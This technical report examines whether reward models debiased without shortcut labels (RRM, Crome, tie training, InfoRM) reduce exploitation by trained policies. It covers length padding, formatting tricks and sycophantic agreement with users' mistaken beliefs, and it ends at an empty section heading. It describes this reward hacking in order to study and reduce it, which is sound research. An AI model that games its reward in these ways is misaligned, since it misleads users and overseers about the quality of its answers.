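# Whether reward models debiased without shortcut labels reduce shortcut exploitation by the trained policy

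## How a reward model's shortcuts reach the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a good tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response to a prompt a single numerical score, higher for the kind of response people preferred. Finally, they adjust the language model, which is now called the policy, so that its responses get high scores. Developers now use RLHF alongside other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

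A reward model learns from data that shows which response people preferred in each comparison, but not why. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer, use more bullet points, or sound more confident, the reward model can learn to score those features directly. A shortcut is a feature like these that predicts which response people preferred in the training data without making a response better. A policy trained with this reward model can then raise its score by padding its responses.

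Debiasing methods try to remove shortcuts from reward models. Many target a known shortcut, usually length, while others try to work without being told what the shortcut is. Both kinds are useful only if the policy trained with the reward model behaves better, which is hard to establish.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The raw material is the preference pair. For a prompt x, annotators compare two responses and mark one as chosen (y⁺) and the other as rejected (y⁻). The usual way to turn such verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking competitors from paired contests. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their scores r:

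P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a predicted preference probability of 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over all pairs. The loss contains no measure of quality, so any feature that widens the gap in the right direction more often than not will lower it.

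Developers can apply the finished reward model in several ways. In best-of-n, they sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, so they can only pick from responses it already produces.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy using the reward model's scores. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses more likely if they scored better than a separate network, the critic, predicted. PPO also clips its updates, so that once the probability of a well-scored response has risen by more than a set fraction since it was sampled, raising it further no longer improves the objective. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *ODIN* that tighter clipping somewhat reduced the exploitation of length. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of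 responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the scores of the rest of the group.

PPO and GRPO normally maximise the score minus a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a fixed reference model (usually the policy as it stood before this stage). If π is the policy and π₀ the reference, the objective is the average of r(x, y) minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), and β sets the price of drift. This objective has an exact solution:

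π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its score. Real training runs approximate this policy and usually stop before reaching it. The size of the scores matters as well as their order. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair alike can still produce different policies.

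Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from turning the same formula round. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

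Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward model can still supply the labels, in which case its shortcuts get into the training data. For example, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had the policy write five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses.

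### A small imbalance and what becomes of it

Longer responses win comparisons partly because annotators are told to choose the more informative response, and giving more information takes more words, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. But raters also mistake length for thoroughness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of comparisons between clinical answers, found that winning responses were systematically longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

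The difference in length between preferred and rejected responses varies considerably across datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 when users of a public chatbot arena voted, compared with 325 and 239 when the language model GPT-4 was the judge. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the lengths are nearly equal, at 956 and 940 characters.

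*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the classic measurements, made with three open datasets and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The models are now dated, but the measurements follow length bias through every stage. The correlations below are between score and length across eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset and source of its labels | Longer response wins | Correlation of reward with length | Average output before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
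|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human annotators) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (upvotes on a technical forum) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (synthetic comparisons) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The longer response is the chosen one in only about 56 to 63% of pairs. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the correlation of 0.72 in the next column means that the reward model scores the longer of two responses higher about 76% of the time, whereas the WebGPT labels favoured it 56% of the time. Some of this increase is expected, because annotators are noisy and a reward model is consistent, so any real tendency in the votes is stronger in the scores. But length is also easier to learn than much else in the data. When Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training, the reward model kept giving the two responses in most pairs similar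 scores. The pairs it ranked confidently were largely those where the longer response had been chosen, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter one had been. Balancing the RLCD data so that longer and shorter responses were chosen equally often only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

The policy then amplifies the shortcut further, and would do so even if the reward model reproduced the annotators' votes perfectly. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two equally good responses to a prompt, and annotators choose the longer one 56% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that matches this preference scores the longer response higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), which here raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. At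 β = 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the optimal policy writes the longer response eleven times as often as the shorter. With a 63% preference, the ratio is about 200 to one. Training that stops early will not reach these ratios, but it should shift the policy in the same direction.

Length is the best-studied shortcut, but policies also pick up formatting shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset with no lists in it and added pairs, amounting to 0.7% of the data, in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one did not. When responses were identical apart from the list, this raised the reward model's preference for the version with a list from 51% to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained on such biased reward models used more lists and bold text. PPO and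 a version of DPO that collects fresh responses during training amplified the formatting more than DPO on a fixed dataset. These online methods keep sampling from a policy that has already moved towards the shortcut, so they have more examples of it to reinforce.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the general rule mathematically. When optimization is weak, the change in any feature of the outputs is approximately its covariance with the reward, measured on the reference model's own responses, divided by β (the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here). They tested this on agreement with a user's mistaken belief, scoring 64 responses per prompt that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then made agreement more common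 on those prompts and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

Some reward models are biased towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong one. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it so strongly that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. A designer who penalises length to offset a presumed bias towards long answers may therefore be correcting in the wrong direction, which is a fair argument for methods that do not require knowing the shortcut beforehand.

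### One shortcut in numbers

A small example shows how much a modest bias can do. Suppose that each response has a quality and a length, both standard normal variables and independent of each other, and that the reward model computes

reward = quality + 0.5 × length

The reward model weights quality twice as heavily as length. The reward has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118 and its correlation with length is 0.5/1.118 = 0.447. This reward model would score the longer of two random responses higher in 65% of pairs, a little above the range in the open datasets.

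Best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 8 draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 64 is 2.34 above. For each standard deviation the reward gains through selection, length increases by an average of 0.447 standard deviations.

| | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in length (standard deviations) | 0.64 | 1.05 |
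| Rise in quality | 1.27 | 2.10 |
| Rise in quality if the reward ignored length | 1.42 | 2.34 |
| Selected responses longer than the average response | 75% | 87% |

Quality rises by about nine tenths of what an unbiased reward would have delivered, so anyone who looked only at quality would think the reward model works well. But the typical output also becomes one standard deviation longer, with no benefit from the added length.

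Somewhat stronger optimisation can undo most of the benefit of halving the reward model's length bias. With a coefficient of 0.25 instead of 0.5, length rises by 0.57 standard deviations at n = 64, nearly as much as it did with the original reward model at n = 8.

Under the KL-regularised optimum, the same reward shifts average length by 0.5/β and average quality by 1/β. At β = 0.5, these shifts are close to those from best-of-64. At β = 0.1, length would rise by five standard deviations, far outside anything the reference model normally writes. The example assumes that the scoring formula still holds at such lengths. A real reward model has not been trained on such responses, so its scores for them may mean very little.

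### What counts as label-free

In this report, debiasing is label-free when no training pair is annotated for the shortcut and the designer supplies no formula for computing it. The data still includes preference labels, but it has no column for "padded" or "flattering", and the loss has no term that counts tokens.

Methods that meet both conditions still differ in how much their designers know about the shortcut. At one end, the designer has no particular shortcut in mind. InfoRM compresses what the reward model can represent and, as Li and colleagues note, places no explicit constraint on any biased attribute. An early experiment by Singhal and colleagues belongs here too. They added artificial pairs in which a response to the prompt, even one that annotators had rejected, is preferred to a response taken from another prompt. These pairs teach relevance and are built without reference to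 length. The later method RRM also mixes responses across prompts.

Other methods use knowledge of likely shortcuts indirectly. Someone writes rules for a language model to follow when rewriting responses, asks a language model which qualities should count, or tunes the training data against a benchmark built around style. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) takes the last approach, using RM-Bench, whose hard split pairs a plainer correct response with a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one. It estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's losses on the benchmark, then reweights the training pairs to improve results on the hard split. Nobody has to annotate the training pairs, but RM-Bench was designed to test for length and Markdown formatting, so success on it is weak evidence about a shortcut that nobody suspected.

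It is not always clear whether a debiasing method uses knowledge of the shortcut. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trains a large reward model jointly with a small one and discards the small one before PPO. Neither model is given information about length, but the small one gets a high learning rate and noisy inputs so that it will learn the length bias and keep it out of the large one. This is best read as indirect knowledge, because the method is designed to target length even though it includes no formula for it.

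A method that requires the designer to specify the shortcut is named-shortcut debiasing, not label-free debiasing. *ODIN* trains one output to track token count and another to be uncorrelated with it, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, which penalises dependence on shortcut features that the designer lists, from length measures to a language model's judgements. Li and colleagues' DIR minimises the mutual information between the reward model's preferences and a bias attribute chosen in advance, where mutual information is a measure of dependence that also captures non-linear relations.

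### Two claims that need separate evidence

Papers on debiasing tend to conflate the claim that the reward model relies less on the shortcut with the claim that a policy optimised against it exploits shortcuts less. Researchers can check the first claim on audit data, a fixed set of responses, by measuring how scores vary with length or how often a padded wrong answer outscores a correct one. To check the second, they need to train the policy, or at least run best-of-n, and examine the outputs.

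A reward model that relies less on a shortcut does not necessarily produce a policy that exploits shortcuts less. Lamparth and colleagues explain that reliance on a feature depends on both the reward model and the responses it scores, and optimisation changes those responses. A correction that brings measured reliance to zero on the audit data can therefore leave some on the text that the new policy writes. A policy that loses one shortcut may also turn to another. Higher held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, does not show that the policy exploits shortcuts less either.

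The random-pairing experiment shows that reducing the correlation between reward and length can fail to shorten the policy's outputs. Random pairing lowered that correlation on all three datasets, from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. After PPO, the average WebGPT output was 139 tokens long, compared with 230 with the ordinary reward model. On Stack, the average barely changed, at 256 tokens compared with 257. On RLCD, outputs were longer, at 112 tokens compared with 94, and simulated judges preferred them only 44% of the time.

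## Training with reshuffled and rewritten responses

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of random pairing. Its robust reward model (RRM) method needs no list of shortcuts. It trains the reward model on responses taken from other prompts, so that features such as length stop predicting which response wins. Policies trained with RRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

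### How RRM builds its training data

Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal S, which is how much better one response serves that prompt than the other. The two responses alone determine an artifact A, which covers length, bold text, bullet points, stock phrases and anything else visible without reading the prompt. The preference label C may depend on S only, or on both S and A. The goal is a reward model in which A has no influence on C.

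Ordinary preference data cannot always show whether a reward model scores quality or relies on a shortcut. If quality and length rise in exact proportion, a model that scores quality and a model that scores length fit the labels equally well. Both responses in every pair also address the prompt, so a reward model can predict the labels well without using the prompt. For example, if the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts tokens is 80% accurate.

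RRM therefore adds comparisons that nobody can settle without the prompt. The procedure shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each example two random partners. It keeps the first example's prompt and pools the chosen and rejected responses of all three, six in total. Six responses make 15 pairs, with labels as follows:

- One pair is the original comparison, and its label stands.
- Eight pairs match a response to this prompt with a response from elsewhere. The on-topic response wins, even if annotators had rejected it in the original comparison.
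- Six pairs contain two responses from elsewhere. These are ties, with a target probability of 50%.

For a prompt about boiling an egg, a clumsy two-line recipe ranks above a polished essay on the French Revolution, and the essay ties with a limerick about cats.

This method makes almost 10 million new pairs from a dataset of 700,000, but most are too easy to teach the model much. So Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter open model from Google. They ran it on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2. They then trained RRM from the same base model on these and the original pairs, 2.4 million in total. This total implies that they kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million new pairs they tested, so the ordinary reward model missed by at least 0.2 on roughly a third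 of comparisons that a person could settle at a glance.

Both reward models take the two responses together as input and output the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each response separately.

### What reshuffling balances and what it leaves alone

The method works on unnamed shortcuts because, before filtering, every response wins four of the new comparisons, all under its own prompt, and loses four, all under other prompts. The winners and losers are therefore the same texts, and they differ only in whether they match the prompt. Any feature of the text alone, such as its length, an emoji or a phrase no one has noticed, is equally common in both groups.

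Filtering then shifts the data against the shortcut by keeping only the pairs that misled the ordinary reward model. These probably include many in which a long, well-formatted, irrelevant response scored higher than a short, relevant one. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. In the filtered mixture, that share is closer to half, and chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

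Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the combined data removes the influence of A on C. The proof is weaker than it sounds because the original pairs, which are the only comparisons between two on-topic responses, stay in the mixture with their imbalance. A sufficiently flexible reward model could fit all the data by scoring responses on relevance, and on length when both are relevant. Since a trained policy nearly always writes relevant responses, such a reward model would be about as easy to exploit as the old one. RRM works only if the network applies what it learned from off-topic pairs to on-topic ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

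Reshuffling also cannot remove a shortcut whose value depends on the prompt. The clearest case is agreement with the user. A response that endorses a mistaken belief flatters the user who stated that belief, but is irrelevant to someone else's prompt. This flattery therefore belongs to S in the causal graph, along with everything the method is meant to preserve. So do repeating the question's wording and answering a yes-or-no question with four paragraphs. The new pairs might even train a reward model to score responses that echo the prompt higher, because echoing is a reliable sign that a response is on topic.

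The opposite problem arises with features that matter for every prompt, such as safety. Reshuffling labels an unsafe response that annotators rejected as the winner when its rival is off-topic, and labels a safe and an unsafe response as a tie when both come from other prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest screening the new pairs with a separate safety model or a language model that applies written rules.

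Results on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known correct answers, were also mixed. Average accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, mostly because of the harder chat comparisons, where it rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Safety also improved, from 78.54% to 83.90%. But accuracy on Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these subjects suffer less from artifacts, but that would better explain why accuracy didn't improve than why it fell. Another possible cause is the rule that an on-topic response always beats an off-topic one. In mathematics, the rejected response is often a wrong solution, and RRM repeatedly presents it as the winner.

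### What the policies did

Liu and colleagues tested the reward models in two ways. For best-of-n, they drew 8 or 64 responses from Gemma-2-9b-it. For DPO, they generated five responses to each prompt with the same model, compared all ten pairs with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst responses for at most two epochs. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. The length-controlled figure adjusts statistically for differences in length.

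| Reward model | Policy | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-8 | 3,072 | 36.87% | 50.14% |
| RRM | Best-of-8 | 1,770 | 47.68% | 53.19% |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 2,992 | 40.52% | 57.62% |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 1,770 | 62.82% | 63.03% |
| Ordinary | DPO | 2,416 | 33.46% | 41.07% |
| ODIN | DPO | 1,559 | 48.29% | 37.13% |
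| RRM | DPO | 1,723 | 52.49% | 43.31% |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 1,722 | 51.73% | 43.24% |

With RRM, responses were 41% shorter than with the ordinary reward model under best-of-64 and 29% shorter after DPO. The raw win rates are perhaps more persuasive, because model judges tend to favour long answers, yet RRM's shorter responses won more often even before any adjustment for length.

The table shows that RRM's policies wrote less than the ordinary reward model's. It has no row for Gemma-2-9b-it before optimisation, so it doesn't show whether they still padded more than the model they started from. In a repeat with smaller reward models, trained from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2b-it, RRM again selected shorter responses than the ordinary reward model, at 1,870 characters compared with 2,316 under best-of-64. But going from 8 samples to 64 lengthened RRM's selections by 7% and the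 ordinary model's by only 2%. This is weak evidence that some preference for length remained, because better responses may have been a little longer in that pool.

ODIN is a useful comparison because its designers specify length as the shortcut to remove. Liu and colleagues trained their own version on the original preference pairs. Its policy wrote about 10% less than RRM's, as expected from a method aimed only at length. RRM's length-controlled win rate was four points higher, and ODIN's raw win rate was lower than even the ordinary reward model's. On MT-Bench, which grades two-turn conversations, ODIN scored 8.39 and RRM 8.31, compared with 7.27 for the ordinary reward model. A designer concerned only with length might reasonably choose ODIN. RRM's advantage in win rate may come from removing other artifacts as well as length bias, but Liu and colleagues measured no surface feature other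 than length in the DPO policies' responses.

The researchers also tested other artifacts by planting them. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random 10% of chosen responses in the training data, then trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model. They sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and checked how often each reward model's top choice contained it. RRM's top choice contained the phrase less often than the ordinary model's. The result was the same for a planted emoji, in a version where the training data also contained planted bold text. These tests come closest to testing an unnamed shortcut, since nothing in RRM's procedure refers to the phrase or the emoji. They are also the easiest case for the method, because a fixed phrase has no connection with the prompt, and because the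 researchers added it to the sampled responses, so no policy had to learn that it raised the reward.

All these experiments used fairly weak optimisation, either best-of-n with at most 64 samples or DPO on one fixed batch of five samples per prompt. Long online reinforcement learning, the kind of training that amplified formatting most in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, would give a policy many more chances to exploit a weakness in the reward model.

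This limitation matters more given the bottom row of the table, which shows that leaving out the ties changed almost nothing. Nearly all of RRM's benefit therefore came from the rule that on-topic responses beat off-topic ones. Singhal and colleagues had used much the same rule, followed by PPO, with disappointing results. The stronger optimisation may explain those results, but so may their older models, smaller datasets and lack of a filtering step. No experiment has separated these explanations by training a policy against RRM with PPO or GRPO.

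### Rewriting answers with Crome

Irrelevant responses are easy to reject, so they teach a reward model to check the topic but little about what makes one relevant answer better than another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, which adds rewritten answers to the reshuffled ones.

For each prompt, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) first lists the qualities that a good answer should have, such as accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to change one quality at a time, making good answers worse and poor answers better. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the version that is better on that quality is labeled as preferred. Srivastava and colleagues call these pairs causal augmentations because they are meant to vary something that causes an answer to be good.

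Rewriting a response to make it more accurate can also make it longer. In an example from the published *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The version rewritten for accuracy is longer because it explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker surfaces absorb radiation. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to value length again.

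Neutral augmentations are there to prevent this. Crome takes a pair of answers, either original or rewritten, and places both under an unrelated question. In another example, two summaries of the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about serial communication standards. Neither answers the question, so the label is a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

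−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

This is smallest when Δ = 0. The same difference in length that accompanied a win under the first question must now have no effect under the second. As in RRM, a filter keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

Crome uses no list of shortcuts, but the language model determines what counts as quality. In the global-warming example, one of the qualities it rewrites for is conciseness, which comes close to naming length as a shortcut. Crome is therefore closer than RRM to the methods that use indirect knowledge of shortcuts.

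Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and an ordinary reward model on the UltraFeedback dataset. With Gemma-2-9b-it as the base and the side-by-side format, average RewardBench accuracy was 87.84% for Crome, 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for the ordinary model. RRM's earlier loss on Reasoning mostly disappeared in this replication. It beat the ordinary model in that category in five of six comparisons, which covered three base models and two reward-model formats. The earlier loss may be due more to the training mixture than to reshuffling.

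For best-of-n, each reward model chose among responses that Gemma-2-9b-it wrote to the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the chosen responses head to head. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| n | Crome wins | RRM wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.03% | 14.13% | 57.84% | 66% |
| 8 | 34.36% | 17.19% | 48.45% | 67% |
| 16 | 41.14% | 20.40% | 38.46% | 67% |
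| 32 | 45.46% | 22.01% | 32.53% | 67% |

Crome's lead grows with n, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise, but this is because ties become rarer. Its share of the decided comparisons hardly changes. Ties probably become rarer because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response when they have more to choose from. By this judge, Crome is consistently better, but its advantage doesn't increase as selection gets stronger.

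Crome's results against the ordinary reward model were almost identical to its results against RRM, with 44.79% wins and 21.88% losses at n = 32. GPT-4 therefore seems to have found RRM's selections about as good as the ordinary model's, a much weaker result for RRM than the AlpacaEval-2 figures. If RRM chose shorter responses and GPT-4 favored longer ones, that preference could have hidden a real improvement, and the win rates are not adjusted for length.

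Srivastava and colleagues also ran best-of-n on two other tasks. On WildGuardTest, which contains harmful and harmless requests, the responses Crome selected complied with fewer harmful requests and refused harmless ones at a similar rate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Crome's selections were correct more often than either rival's. None of these best-of-n results measures length or padding. Extra words can't easily inflate the mathematics result, since the final answer is either right or wrong, but a correct solution can still be much longer than necessary.

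The 2025 paper trained no policies. The published version adds policies trained with DPO and reports substantial gains in win rate over the baselines on benchmarks including AlpacaEval 2.0. This extends the evidence from selecting responses to changing the model that writes them. The gains are only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because win rates can rise whether responses get longer or shorter.

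### Tie labels on their own

Ties added little to RRM's DPO results, but Crome's reward models ranked responses more accurately with them than without. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies ties in isolation and explains their effect mathematically. Its method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses to ordinary preference data, picks the winner of each tied pair at random, and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

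The theory covers a simplified policy whose preference between two responses is a weighted sum of differences in their features, trained only a short way from its reference model. Some features determine quality and others are shortcuts. With one of each, both scaled to the same size, the weight that DPO gives the shortcut is proportional to

(m_s − ρ m_q) / (1 − ρ²)

Here m_s and m_q are the average amounts by which winners exceed losers on the shortcut and on quality, and ρ measures how closely the two differences move together. A shortcut can gain weight because winners have more of it or because it is correlated with quality. The two effects cancel when winners exceed losers on the shortcut by exactly the amount that its correlation with quality would predict. Otherwise some weight remains, and more comparisons of the same kind only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

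A tie changes this because its two responses have the same quality, so any preference the policy has between them must come from shortcuts. With random labels, the average loss is the same expression that Crome uses, so training pushes the preference towards zero and leaves the weight on quality largely unchanged. The effect is stronger when there are more ties and when their responses differ more on the shortcut. If 30% of the pairs are ties and the shortcut varies five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, then in the simplest version of the theory the shortcut's weight falls to at most 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5), or 32%, of what it was.

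This can work without anyone naming the shortcut, provided that the tied responses happen to differ in it. Moya and colleagues describe three ways to find ties: alter a known shortcut directly, vary a list of suspected shortcuts such as verbosity and formatting, or take responses from other prompts, as RRM does. They call the last option fully agnostic, but their language-model experiment altered a known shortcut directly.

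In that experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read descriptions of two hotels and recommended one. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as street number, building age and lobby size also tracked quality almost perfectly in the training data. Ordinary DPO on 5,000 comparisons gave 92.25% accuracy on similar test data. Accuracy dropped to 74.00% when the irrelevant details were random and to 64.20% when their relationship with quality was reversed. When ties made up 30% of the training data, accuracy was 92.40% on similar test data, 82.85% with random details and 86.70% with the relationship reversed.

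The ties in that result paired a hotel with the most favourable irrelevant details against one with the least favourable, so the designers knew which shortcut they were trying to remove. In a second version, the irrelevant details followed quality as usual. This version still raised accuracy on the reversed test to 76.90%, achieving a little over half of the full improvement. The second result better indicates how well ties might work against a shortcut nobody suspects.

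These experiments test a policy only narrowly. The model chose between two options, so it produced no free text to measure for length or padding. It also learned directly from comparisons through DPO, without a separate reward model. Moya and colleagues did run one experiment with a learned reward, in which the policy picked the highest-scoring of five items under a linear reward with four features. Ties reduced the weight on the shortcut and improved the choices, as the theory predicts.

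*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows that a tie has no effect if the policy already has no preference between its two responses. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, the best rule that needs little computation is to keep the ties on which the policy has the strongest preference. RRM's filter similarly discards ties that the ordinary reward model already scores near 50%. On a version of the hotel task with the relationship reversed, 500 ties selected by the paper's rule gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the safe response in the training data usually had more emojis than the unsafe one. With that pattern reversed at test time, selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy and random ties 59.3%. Selecting ties requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but creating the emoji ties did, because the researchers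 deleted every emoji from the safe response. They leave natural preference data to future work.

With natural data, someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good. A commenter on the researchers' own account, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, objected that the judge may fall for the same surface features that the ties are supposed to neutralise. If a padded answer looks better than it is, the judge will call it equal to a concise answer that is actually better. The researchers agreed that tie training cannot take a policy beyond the best judgement available. They argued that it can still reduce reliance on features that fool a hasty judge but not a careful one. Ties between off-topic responses avoid this problem, since two answers to the wrong question are clearly equally useless. But they include no pairs of relevant answers that deserve the same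 score, which is the comparison the reward model will make most often once a policy starts optimising against it.

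## Limiting what the reward model can represent

RRM and Crome change the comparisons that a reward model learns from. Other methods keep the same comparisons but restrict what the model can carry from the text to the score. This compression is meant to make the model keep what matters to people and drop everything else, including shortcuts that nobody has listed. Policies trained with InfoRM, the best-tested of these methods, wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. It is less clear that this happened because compression removed shortcuts, since a shortcut helps predict which response people chose and a compressed model keeps whatever predicts that choice.

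### The information bottleneck

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a narrow stage between the language model and the reward. An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and response into a long internal vector and computes the reward directly from it. InfoRM's encoder instead outputs a mean μ and a spread τ for each of about 128 numbers, then samples each number as s = μ + τε, where ε is standard normal noise. These numbers form the latent representation S, and a small network g computes the reward from S alone.

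If X is the text and Y the preference label, training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − λ I(X; S | Y)

I is mutual information, and λ (β in the paper) sets the strength of compression. The first term favours a representation that predicts the label. The second penalises any information the representation holds about the text beyond what the label provides, such as the text's topic.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues optimise a variational bound, a computable expression that the true objective can never fall below. It replaces the penalty with I(X; S), which is at least as large, and bounds that by the distance between each response's distribution and a fixed standard normal. The loss for one pair is then

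−log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) + λ [ KL( p(S | x, y⁺) ‖ N(0, I) ) + KL( p(S | x, y⁻) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second adds a penalty of ½(μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²) for each latent number. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and τ = 1, which makes the number pure noise, unrelated to the response. Training lets a number vary with the text only if this lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by more than it raises the penalty.

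### Why a predictive shortcut can survive

The objective uses annotators' choices but not their reasons for them. If annotators chose longer responses partly because they were longer, length helps predict the label, so the objective's first term favours keeping information about length.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a biased reward, that annotators' choices follow quality + 0.5 × length, and that quality and length are independent. Let the encoder output a single number, a × quality + b × length, plus noise. With the noise fixed, the average penalty on this number depends only on a² + b², so quality and length are penalized equally. For any given penalty, the number best predicts the annotators' choices when b is half of a. A larger λ makes the signal weaker relative to the noise, but length keeps half the weight of quality.

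The encoder can store even a weak shortcut such as length, which predicts 56 to 63% of choices in the open datasets and so carries only 0.01 to 0.05 bits of information about each one. It can store length and quality in the same number, as in the example, and 128 numbers leave plenty of room in any case.

Compression should still help in some cases. It discourages the model from memorising patterns that fit the training pairs by chance. It can also remove a feature that adds nothing to what the representation already holds, and Miao and colleagues' account of length relies on this second effect. They argue that annotators favour detailed answers, which take more words, but that length alone is irrelevant to preference. If so, a reward model that measures detail accurately gains nothing from length, and the bottleneck should discard length.

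This reply assumes that annotators care only about detail and that the reward model measures detail well. Both assumptions are often false, and the clinical comparisons described earlier cast doubt on the first. Suppose the first is true, but the model's reading of detail contains as much error as signal, and detail and length have a correlation of 0.7. The best linear estimate of detail then gives one standard deviation of length about the same weight as one standard deviation of the reading, because length provides information about detail that the noisy reading misses.

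### What InfoRM did to policies

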